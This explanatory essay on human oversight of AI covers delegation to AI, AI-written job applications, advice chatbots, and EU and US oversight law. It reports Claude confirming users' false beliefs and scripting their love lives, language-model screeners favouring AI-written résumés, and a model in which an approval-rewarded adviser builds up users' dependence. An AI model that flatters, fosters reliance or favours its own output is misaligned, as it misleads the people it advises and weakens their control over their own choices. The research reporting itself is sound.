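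In the models, each person decides how much to delegate based on how well the AI performs. Institutions can require people to practise regardless. The US Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American airlines, recommends that pilots fly by hand more often in quiet parts of a flight. Hospitals could do something similar, but doctors practising on real patients might miss polyps. In Norway, AI increased the share of patients in whom less experienced doctors found polyps by 7.6 percentage points. If these doctors worked without AI one day in five, they would miss polyps that it would have helped them find in about 15 of every thousand patients. Practising on a simulator, as Bainbridge suggested for plant operators, would avoid this. AI did not measurably help the experienced doctors, so a day without it would do their patients little or no harm. A hospital can estimate these effects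 only if it records detection without AI separately, as van de Sande and colleagues advise.

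## Job applications and personal advice

People looking for a job or wondering whether to leave a partner decide for themselves how much to rely on AI. Nobody can tell them to go without it on some days, as a hospital can tell its doctors. In hiring, applicants and employers each have a reason to use AI because the other side does, whereas someone who asks AI for personal advice has no opponent, usually has no deadline, and is free to ignore the answer.

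### What a cover letter used to show

Employers read cover letters partly as evidence of effort. According to the economist Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling, a signal is informative if good workers can send it more easily than bad ones. A letter tailored to one job used to meet that condition because it took time that only a serious, capable applicant would find worth spending, but a language model can now write one in seconds.

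In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured how the value of cover letters changed on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. Their data covered 61,000 small coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and 2.7 million applications. A language model scored over half of the written proposals from 0 to 18 for how well they fitted the job. Signs of tailoring counted double, but did not count if the worker had pasted almost the same text into another application.

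Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances as much as lowering the price by $26. By the spring and summer of 2024, a one-standard-deviation increase was worth about $15. The estimates imply that the value of one extra point fell more steeply, from about $9 to $3, because scores had also become more spread out.

Employers had good reason to lose interest. In the earlier period, workers who spent longer on a proposal scored higher and were more likely to do the job well once hired. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, introduced in April 2023, workers who spent less time scored higher, and the scores no longer predicted whether they would complete the job successfully.

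To estimate how this changes who gets work, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT, then removed the written proposals. Employers in the model hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. Wages fell by 5 percent because able workers, who tend to charge more, could no longer use proposals to show their ability. Employers were about as well off as before, since lower wages offset the worse work.

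The simulation models an extreme case, since real employers in 2024 still gave the proposals some weight. The jobs were also tiny, and before ChatGPT the median applicant spent 42 seconds reading the listing and writing a proposal. A company filling a permanent job also has interviews and references, so it would probably lose less.

### More applications than employers read

The average job in this sample attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, though employers posted about as many jobs a month as before. Most of the increase came from new applicants. The number of applicants rose from 92,000 to 134,000, while the average number of applications each submitted rose from about 10 to 13. The website's AI tool wrote 14 percent of the later applications, and it is unknown how many more applicants used ChatGPT separately. AI likely contributed to the increase by making applications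 easier to write, but these figures don't rule out other causes, such as more people looking for freelance work.

Galdin and Silbert estimate from clicks and rankings that employers considered about 12 applications per job before and 17 after, so the share they considered fell from roughly 41 to 27 percent. The website's software ranks applicants mostly by their reputation on the site and ignores what they wrote. An employer who looks at 17 out of 63 applications is therefore letting software choose most of the 17. This is hard on able newcomers, who have no reputation on the site and used to be able to show their ability in a cover letter.

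This is the volume mechanism. As with the trading firms, no one controls the pace, and one applicant who sends fewer, more careful letters barely shortens the employer's queue.

### Writing for the screener

Some employers now have language models read the applications as well. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether such a model would favour text it had written. They took 2,245 real résumés from before language models were common and had several models rewrite the short opening summary of each candidate, using the rest of the résumé. A model then chose the stronger of two summaries of the same person, its own and the human one. Xu and colleagues kept the lengths similar and shuffled the order.

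After adjustment for measurable features of the writing, the larger models preferred their own summaries to human-written ones by 67 to 82 percentage points. GPT-4o had the strongest preference, at 82 points, which means it would choose its own summary in about 91 of 100 otherwise equal pairs. Eighteen human judges also compared some of the summaries, and the models kept choosing their own even when the judges thought the human-written one was better.

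Part of this "self-preference" may be a general preference for AI-written text. When models compared their own summaries with another model's, the results were mixed, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. If so, an applicant can get most of the advantage from any good model, without guessing which one an employer uses.

Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. In each round, a model picked four of ten résumés, five with human-written summaries and five with its own summaries of the same candidates. Although the candidates were the same, the résumés with AI summaries were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest advantage in fields such as sales and accounting. At 60 percent, they would fill about two and a half of the four places instead of two.

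This gives applicants a reason to write for the screener, which could complete a feedback loop in which AI makes applications easier to produce, their number leads employers to screen with AI, and the screening rewards applicants who used AI. The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others. No researcher in either study observed an applicant tailoring a résumé to a model, and the models that Xu and colleagues tested are now old.

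Help with writing can also benefit both applicants and employers. Xu and colleagues cite a study by Wiles and colleagues in which software that improved people's résumés led to more hiring, perhaps because employers could more easily see applicants' abilities. Before ChatGPT, though, employers on Freelancer.com paid more for workers who tailored their applications, but not measurably more for those who wrote well in general.

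The proposed fixes mostly involve more AI. Telling GPT-4o to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote a summary reduced its bias from 82 points to 61. Giving the decision to a panel of GPT-4o and two much smaller models reduced it to 30. But a panel can become less biased without making better choices. If the two small models had chosen at random, the bias would still have halved, to 41. An employer could avoid much of the problem by leaving the summary out of the screening, since it is mainly a polished retelling of facts listed further down.

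### Tests in person

Some employers have returned to in-person interviews. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in June 2025 that the company would reintroduce at least one in-person round to make sure that candidates knew the fundamentals. Able applicants find an in-person test without AI easier than weak ones do, so it helps employers tell them apart, as cover letters used to. On Freelancer.com, where employers and freelancers may live on different continents, an employer can split a job into parts and pay for each separately, so a small first part could serve as a test.

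Both methods are practical only for a few candidates. Spending an hour with each of 63 applicants would take nearly eight working days, so the employer will probably test only five. If a language model still chooses those five, people have regained control of the final decision, but the model has eliminated the other 58 applicants. The employer could instead use a rule for the first cut, such as drawing lots among everyone with the required qualification. This would miss some excellent people, but applicants could not improve their chances with better prose, and anyone could check that the employer had followed the rule.

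Employers can make these changes on their own, regardless of any legal duties on hiring software. Applicants have less choice, because those who refuse to use AI for a résumé give up an advantage that other applicants keep.

### Asking Claude what to do

Unlike job applicants, people seeking personal advice face no competitive pressure to use AI, so they are a better test of what people do with it when nothing pushes them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025 to find out how often an assistant might leave people less in charge of their own lives. They define people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

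A transcript seldom reveals a person's real values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly counted conversations that could undermine the user's own judgment, rather than confirmed cases. They looked for Claude confirming false or dubious beliefs, making moral judgments for the user, or taking over decisions that depend on the user's values. They used Claude models to read the conversations because there were so many and to protect privacy. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the potential for harm in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

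Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe distortion of reality, occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but under 1 percent of those on software.

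In the worst examples, Claude told people they were right to believe they were being stalked or had a divine mission, using words like "CONFIRMED". Other users asked for complete scripts for their love lives and got the exact wording, the emojis and how many hours to wait before sending. Claude more often erred by agreeing too eagerly, or by claiming to know what a partner it had never met was thinking, than by inventing facts, which it seldom did. Most of the users actively sought the verdict or the script.

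The harm was sometimes visible in the conversation. In about one conversation in 2,000, the user had acted on a false belief. In fewer than one in 5,000, the user had sent a message or taken another step and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, since few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went badly.

The severe rates are less precise than they look. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human rating more than 95 percent of the time, but on a four-level scale, Claude could still have rated many moderate cases as severe, or the reverse. The study also covers only one company's assistant, and some of the study's authors worked for that company, though the results are mostly unfavorable to it.

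Sharma and colleagues also looked for a trend in over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common over that year, with a sharp rise around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. Part of the rise came from more people discussing personal matters, but the rate also grew within those topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different users may have been leaving ratings. New Claude models came out at about the same time, but the rise was too gradual for a new model to explain it alone.

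Users gave a thumbs up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to the average conversation. They also rated conversations highly when they had come to believe something false and acted on it. Ratings fell below average only where people had acted against their own values, often because they already regretted what they had done. User ratings are therefore a poor safeguard, because they fail when people don't know something is wrong.

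### Following a wrong answer

People may also accept bad advice when the question has a correct answer they could work out. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a tool for part of a task while still thinking about the result, as people do with a calculator.

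Shaw and Nave gave people seven puzzles in which a tempting answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Some participants could consult an AI assistant. Without telling them, Shaw and Nave had instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, at random.

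In the first experiment, with 359 people, participants with access to the assistant consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93 percent of its correct answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No assistant available | 45.8% |
| Assistant gave the right answer | 71.0% |
| Assistant gave the wrong answer | 31.5% |

Across good and bad advice, people with the assistant got about 51 percent right, slightly better than without it, even though the assistant was wrong about half the time. Their confidence rose from 65 to 77 on a scale of 100, more than their accuracy did, and did not fall significantly when they had received more wrong answers.

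In a second experiment, people followed 75 percent of the wrong answers when they had unlimited time and 72 percent when they had 30 seconds per puzzle, so haste did not explain why they followed them. Giving people more time to check does not mean they will use it, as the programmers who approved nearly every command also showed.

Money and feedback did help in a third experiment, in which some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42 percent of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20 percent in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of its correct answers, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. But they still followed more than half of the wrong answers. Shaw and Nave combined the payment with the feedback, so it is unclear which mattered more.

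Because the assistant was rigged, the participants look more foolish than they were. Ordinary chatbots are right far more than half the time on such puzzles, and the participants had no reason to expect a trick. Someone who gets 46 percent right alone would be sensible to follow an assistant that is right 95 percent of the time, and Shaw and Nave agree that deferring to a better system can be rational. But the participants would need some way to notice when the assistant had become worse, and without feedback most did not notice.

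People rarely get feedback on personal decisions. Someone who leaves a husband or a job isn't told right away whether it was the right choice, and there may be no correct answer to compare it with.

### Advice that helps

In a randomised trial of 2,302 people in Britain, 75 percent of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes later reported following its advice (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2025). The figure was still 60 percent for serious problems and high-stakes recommendations, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*. In the long run, the advice did no more for their well-being than a casual chat with the AI. This result is disappointing, but it doesn't indicate widespread harm, and a single conversation with a friend might do no better.

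AI can give good advice. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts rated language models' answers as better overall, more effective and warmer than the most popular human answers on Reddit. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons. It also cites work by Cheng and colleagues showing that models flatter people more than human advisers do, so a warm answer may be rated highly partly because it is agreeable.

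AI can also give people more control by helping them challenge institutions that know more than they do. In 2025 an American described online how he had used Claude to review a hospital bill of about $195,000 for a relative's last hours. Claude pointed out duplicate charges, and by his account the hospital settled for $33,000. He relied heavily on AI, but without it he would have had to rely on the hospital or pay an expert. The hospital could also check his objections, so it would probably have caught any that were wrong. If millions of people did the same, hospitals and insurers would have a reason to respond with AI, and billing disputes could start to resemble hiring, with AI on both sides.

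### When the only overseer is the person being advised

Someone who asks a chatbot about their marriage has full authority over the decision and plenty of time to make it, but lacks an independent source of information. The chatbot hears one side of the quarrel, from the person who will then judge whether its answer sounds right. An answer that repeats the person's own view in better words can feel like outside confirmation. Stanislav Petrov could telephone the radar operators for an independent check, and the nearest equivalent here is a friend who knows both partners.

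Freedom to ignore advice may also protect people less over a year than over one conversation. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models this by treating reliance as something that the advice itself can change. Let *ε* be the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each exchange it becomes

(1 − *δ*)*ε* + *η*(1 − *ε*)

where *η* is how strongly the message encourages reliance and *δ* is how fast reliance fades. With *η* at 0.1 and *δ* at 0.05, a person who starts out fully independent follows the advice 54 percent of the time after ten exchanges, and eventually two thirds of the time. The person never decides to hand anything over.

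Oberman then considers an adviser whose reward is the person's approval in each exchange. In short relationships, the adviser earns the most reward by simply answering. Beyond a certain length, it earns more by first building up the person's reliance. In one worked example, the switch comes between fifteen and sixteen exchanges, so a safety test with short conversations would miss the problem. Erasing the adviser's memory often enough removes the incentive, but users would lose the convenience of an assistant that remembers them.

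The model leaves out people who use advice to form their own plans, which is what a good adviser hopes for. It also does not show that any real assistant behaves this way. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the reward models that Anthropic uses to score answers in training, on 360 invented conversations designed to tempt an assistant into taking over. Selecting answers by the reward model's scores did not much change how common disempowering replies were.

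Outside supervision is difficult because few people would want a company or an official to read their conversations about a divorce. Software that counts worrying patterns without showing anyone the text, as in Sharma's study, is a reasonable compromise, though it again means using AI to monitor AI. A simpler measure would be to ask users for ratings later. Luettgau and colleagues asked people after two weeks what they had done and how they felt. A company could do the same with users who agree, and train its models on those answers instead of on the thumbs up at the end of a chat. This would still miss people who continue to believe something false, who most need somebody else to talk to.

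## Laws that require a human to oversee AI

The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of some AI systems, whereas trading firms, armies and hospitals have mostly decided for themselves how closely people should check their machines. Article 14 of the Act sets out what the oversight should consist of. From 2 December 2027, for example, an employer in the EU that uses AI to rank job applicants will have to assign a trained person to oversee it.

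### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes two ways a system can fall into that class. The system can be part of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside assessment under EU law before sale. It can also serve a listed purpose in one of eight sensitive areas, which include employment, education, public benefits, policing, border control and the courts. A system in one of these areas is not high-risk if it only does a narrow or preparatory task, unless it profiles people. Software that scores job applicants is therefore high-risk, but software that only puts their résumés into a common format probably is not.

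The EU AI Act's human oversight rule for high-risk systems covers hiring software and probably the AI that marks growths during a colonoscopy. The Act excludes military systems, and most trading programs, coding agents and general chatbots fall outside the high-risk class. So Europe's most detailed rule on human oversight does not cover most systems that act too fast for a person to follow.

The duties fall on two parties. The provider, which makes the system, has to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the amended text, lists five things the overseer must be able to do:

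- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves oddly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse what it produced
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. The deployer must also suspend the system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed could be dangerous. Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, complains that the Act does not address whether overseers will have the skills, attention or motivation for the job. He is wrong about skills, which Article 26 covers, but right about attention and motivation.

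Neither article mentions review time. Together they provide for information, skill and authority, but a reviewer who has all three still cannot check much in 20 seconds per case. A regulator could argue that "necessary support" includes enough time, or that hurried review is not effective oversight, but an employer could reply that the law sets no minimum time.

Article 14 is unusual among laws in naming a psychological tendency, automation bias. But it only requires that overseers be enabled to stay aware of the bias, and people can be aware of a bias and still have it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the focus on providers neglects how the system's design and the setting in which people use it cause the bias. A provider can print a warning in the manual but has no say in how many cases a reviewer handles each day.

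Inspectors will also find compliance hard to measure. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that ordinary compliance tests do not easily fit human oversight requirements. A laboratory can confirm that a stop button works, but whether a bored official will press it at the right moment depends on the official, the workload and the employer.

The strictest provision covers software that identifies people at a distance, such as from camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although governments can waive this requirement for policing and border control if they consider it disproportionate. Two reviewers can still miss most errors. If each caught 14 percent, about the rate of the testers in Anthropic's coding study, together they would catch about a quarter, or fewer if they tended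 to miss the same ones.

### The new dates

Article 14 was due to take effect for the eight sensitive areas on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, the new date for uses such as hiring, education, credit assessment and policing is 2 December 2027. For AI inside regulated products, the start was delayed by a year to 2 August 2028.

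The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, attributes the delay to the late arrival of both the technical standards that tell companies how to comply and the national bodies meant to assess them. That is a fair reason, since a company can hardly demonstrate effective oversight before there is an agreed standard for doing so.

A high-risk system already in use when the EU AI Act's rules for such systems start is exempt until its design changes significantly. An employer could buy a screening program in November 2027 and keep using it for years without Article 14 applying, as long as nobody altered it much. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

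The same law weakened a general duty to train staff. All organisations that make or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they have to take measures to support their staff's learning. The separate requirement for trained overseers of high-risk systems remains.

### Decisions without any person, and weapons

Article 22 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers decisions made by machines alone that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone, such as refusing a loan. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes it as a general ban on such decisions, with exceptions for cases such as explicit consent or contractual necessity.

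The ban stops applying once a person takes a real part in the decision. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* explains that regulators do not accept a token review. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the machine and enough knowledge to weigh the data. Applicants, however, can rarely see how carefully anyone reviewed their file. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) expect that most uses of AI involve some human role and so fall outside the ban, leaving the people affected with little information about that role. In December 2023, the EU's highest court narrowed this exception by ruling that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as the decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

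Article 22 had not changed by early December 2026, but it might. In November 2025 the Commission proposed moving away from the article's general ban and making automated decisions easier. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early compromise among the member states appeared to drop that change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' agreed position on 21 October. Cornelißen, in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which the Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate.

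The American rule on autonomous weapons is looser. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not require a person to approve each shot. American diplomats have explained that the appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation, and that people can exercise judgment by deciding where, when and why to use a weapon. This flexibility suits missile defence, but the wording is too broad to give an officer much help in deciding whether a particular arrangement falls short.

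The directive's more concrete safeguard is that senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before the military develops it and again before the military fields it. Operator-supervised systems that defend a base against fast or massed attacks are exempt from this review, and Patriot in automatic mode fits that description. The directive is Pentagon policy, not a statute, so the department can rewrite it and then notify Congress within 30 days. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board could presumably also waive some of the directive's testing requirements.

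### Ben Green's objection

These rules all assume that a suitable person can oversee the machine. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, challenged that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies and found that they either restricted decisions made without a person, stressed that officials could overrule the computer, or asked for meaningful human input. He then compared these policies with experiments on how people use algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect.

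Green also claims that such a policy can be worse than none. An agency that buys a doubtful algorithm should have to defend it, but if a person signs each decision, the agency can say that the algorithm only advises. In Green's words, quoted by Wilson and colleagues, the promise of oversight helps to "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government." When something goes wrong, the clerk who signed is blamed, even though the clerk did not choose the software or set the number of cases per day.

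Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) favour human oversight and want to make it work, but in *Keeping an Eye on AI* they also warn of an illusion of control, in which overseers are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so. Wilson and colleagues call the public relations side of this "humanwashing," after greenwashing, because the phrase "human in the loop" reassures readers without telling them what the human does.

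The first claim has more evidence behind it than the second. Testing whether oversight rules make agencies adopt worse algorithms would require knowing what the agencies would have bought without the rules, and some might have automated the whole decision. A weak reviewer may also be better than none when an algorithm's decision is plainly absurd. Green's argument is strongest where a person's approval replaces other safeguards, such as testing the algorithm before use.

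### Job centres in Poland

A Polish scheme shows that the power to overrule a computer program can have little effect. In 2014 Poland's job centres began using a program to sort unemployed people into three groups. A clerk interviewed each person and entered the answers, and the program calculated a profile that determined what help the person could get. People in the first group supposedly needed little help. Those in the second could get the full range of training and subsidies, while those in the third, whom the program rated furthest from a job, could get very little.

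The clerk could change the profile, but official figures showed that clerks did so in only 0.58 percent of cases. The reasons included lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors, and a belief that the computer was objective, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), a study by Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group.

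A low rate of changes does not prove bad oversight, since a reviewer of a perfect system would never change anything. But even if every change was right, clerks corrected at most 58 wrong profiles in ten thousand. That would be enough only if the program misplaced fewer than one person in a hundred, which seems unlikely when it relies on a short questionnaire about someone's life. The figure leaves out clerks who adjusted an answer before the program calculated the profile.

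Two of the clerks' three reasons for accepting the program's profiles were practical rather than psychological. The clerks met each person face to face and had the legal authority to overrule the program in individual cases, but doing so took time and invited questions. A training course on automation bias would not have changed that. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of the scheme in 2018 because the government had specified the data it collected in a regulation when it should have used a statute. After the ruling and a campaign against the profiling, the government abolished it in 2019.

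### When a second look helps

The closest experiment to a test of Article 14 is *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the Commission's own research centre. Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI that either discriminated or was programmed to be fair. The professionals followed both systems equally often, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews afterwards, they said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI.

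Here the design of the software mattered more than having a reviewer. Professionals made less biased choices with the fair system, though their own prejudices still affected those choices. The result suggests that regulators who want fair hiring would do better to test the software for bias than to rely on recruiters to notice it, because discrimination shows up across hundreds of decisions and a recruiter sees one at a time.

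The timing of the AI's advice also matters. In *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process* (2024), Ujué Agudo and colleagues asked people to judge whether defendants were guilty, with help from a supposed AI that was sometimes wrong. Wrong advice misled people more when they saw it before forming their own view than when they saw it afterwards. This supports Mitchell and colleagues' recommendation that reviewers write down an opinion first, but reviewers then have to do the whole task themselves, and the office loses most of the time the AI was meant to save.

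Wilson and colleagues summarise a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of over a hundred studies. The review compared people working with AI against whichever of the two did better alone. On average the combination did worse, with the largest losses on decisions, though it did better on tasks that involved creating something. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

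A better model can improve the result even when the person working with it makes it less accurate than it would be alone, so Wilson and colleagues' inference that better models may lead to poorer outcomes does not quite follow. Suppose a person is right 80 percent of the time. With an AI that is right 70 percent of the time, the pair might reach 83 percent, three points above the better partner. With an AI that is right 90 percent of the time, the pair might reach 87 percent, which is three points below the better partner but four points above the first pair. The finding does mean that a reviewer who is less accurate than the AI will often replace a right answer with a wrong one. A law that requires review in such a task needs some reason other than average accuracy.

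There are reasons to require human oversight even when it rarely improves decisions on average. A reviewer may still stop an occasional monstrous error, and someone refused a benefit may deserve a hearing from a human regardless. The GDPR gives people subject to a permitted automated decision the right to human intervention and to contest the result. A reviewer hearing a complaint is much better placed to judge a case than one clicking through every case, because the complainant brings facts that the computer never had.

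### Making the institution prove it

Green wants to move the burden from the reviewer to the agency, rather than have governments drop oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one for the decision at all and show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the case, and elected bodies could reject it.

How often reviewers overrule the computer is not enough to show whether they reduce errors. For example, a computer might get 500 of 10,000 yes-or-no decisions wrong, and reviewers might change 100 of the 10,000. Errors would fall to 440 if 80 of those changes were right, but rise to 540 if only 30 were. The agency therefore needs to know the right answer for at least a sample of cases, perhaps by having a separate team decide them slowly without the computer. That is expensive, and for some decisions, such as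 who deserves a place at university, people will disagree about the right answer.

Gaube and colleagues similarly define effective oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and they divide the work among several layers. For example, a radiologist corrects individual reports, a developer watches for a decline in accuracy over months, and a compliance officer can order changes. The slower layers can catch patterns that nobody would see in a single case, including the kind of discrimination that the professionals in Gaudeul's study let through. But a fault that is visible only across many cases has already affected people by the time anyone finds it.

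An agency can also test its reviewers by slipping known errors into their work, as Mitchell and colleagues suggested for programmers. The World Economic Forum's article recommends that reviewers have to show they can override the system, whereas current rules tend to require only that a reviewer be present. It also recommends that institutions require regular practice without AI. The article cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots erred about 55 percent of the time when they had the information to catch the machine's error. Pilots are highly trained, so a training certificate is poor evidence that someone will notice a mistake.

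Testing becomes more important as AI systems improve, because paying people to look carefully gets harder. Hallsworth cites a paper on the "human-AI contracting paradox", in which supervision costs more as the AI becomes more accurate. For example, if checking a file properly takes a reviewer a dollar's worth of effort, a bonus for each error found must exceed $20 when one file in 20 is wrong, and $1,000 when one in 1,000 is. Planting errors gives reviewers more to find, which lowers the bonus needed.

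The remaining option is to let the system issue only as many decisions as people can check. If a proper review takes ten minutes, one person can do at most 48 in an eight-hour day, so an office with ten reviewers could let its software issue no more than 480 decisions a day. Hallsworth proposes a limit on how many AI systems one person supervises. He cites a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 workers in which those who had to oversee AI closely reported 12 percent more mental fatigue. A cap of this kind would address reviewers' time, which Articles 14 and 26 do not, and an inspector could verify it from the logs the Act already requires. Decisions would take longer, however. People waiting for a benefit might prefer a quick decision with a good right of appeal, and for routine approvals they would probably be right.

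### Whether people should keep deciding

Green thinks that if people cannot check an algorithm, governments should hesitate to use it. Others see the same weakness in human oversight but conclude that people should eventually stop overseeing AI. The heads of AI companies quarreled publicly over this in November 2026.

On 25 November Axios reported, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any person). It also cited past remarks by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about handing life-critical decisions to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic responded that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

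Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report. Both accounts can be true, because some employees may hold a view that their chief executive rejects. All three executives run businesses that sell AI to make decisions or act on them, so their agreement about keeping humans in charge does not settle how much people would decide.

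The case for letting AI make decisions is stronger than the headline suggested. If an AI makes fewer fatal mistakes than doctors or drivers, more people will die when humans replace its right answers with wrong ones, and Vaccaro's review suggests that this happens often where the AI is better. A person who insists on deciding for the sake of human dignity exposes the patient to that risk. The argument is strongest for tasks with a clear measure of success. It is much weaker for choosing goals, because a record of accuracy can't settle disagreements about what to aim for. It also depends on someone still being able to notice if the AI gets worse.

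Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. On 30 October he told a group of AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, according to *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (Catholic World News, October 2026). He also warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. His concern is therefore partly about who answers for a decision, and more accurate AI would not resolve it. He added that many of the ethical principles are already known, but that the world lacks institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice.

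Amodei's distinction between tasks and government is sensible for a self-driving car, but the Polish program would have been hard to classify. Each calculation was a quick clerical task that a clerk could reverse, but together the calculations determined which of the country's unemployed could get help, which is a political decision. The Pope's list of life, freedom and force might not cover the program either, because the third group mostly lost a training course or a subsidy.
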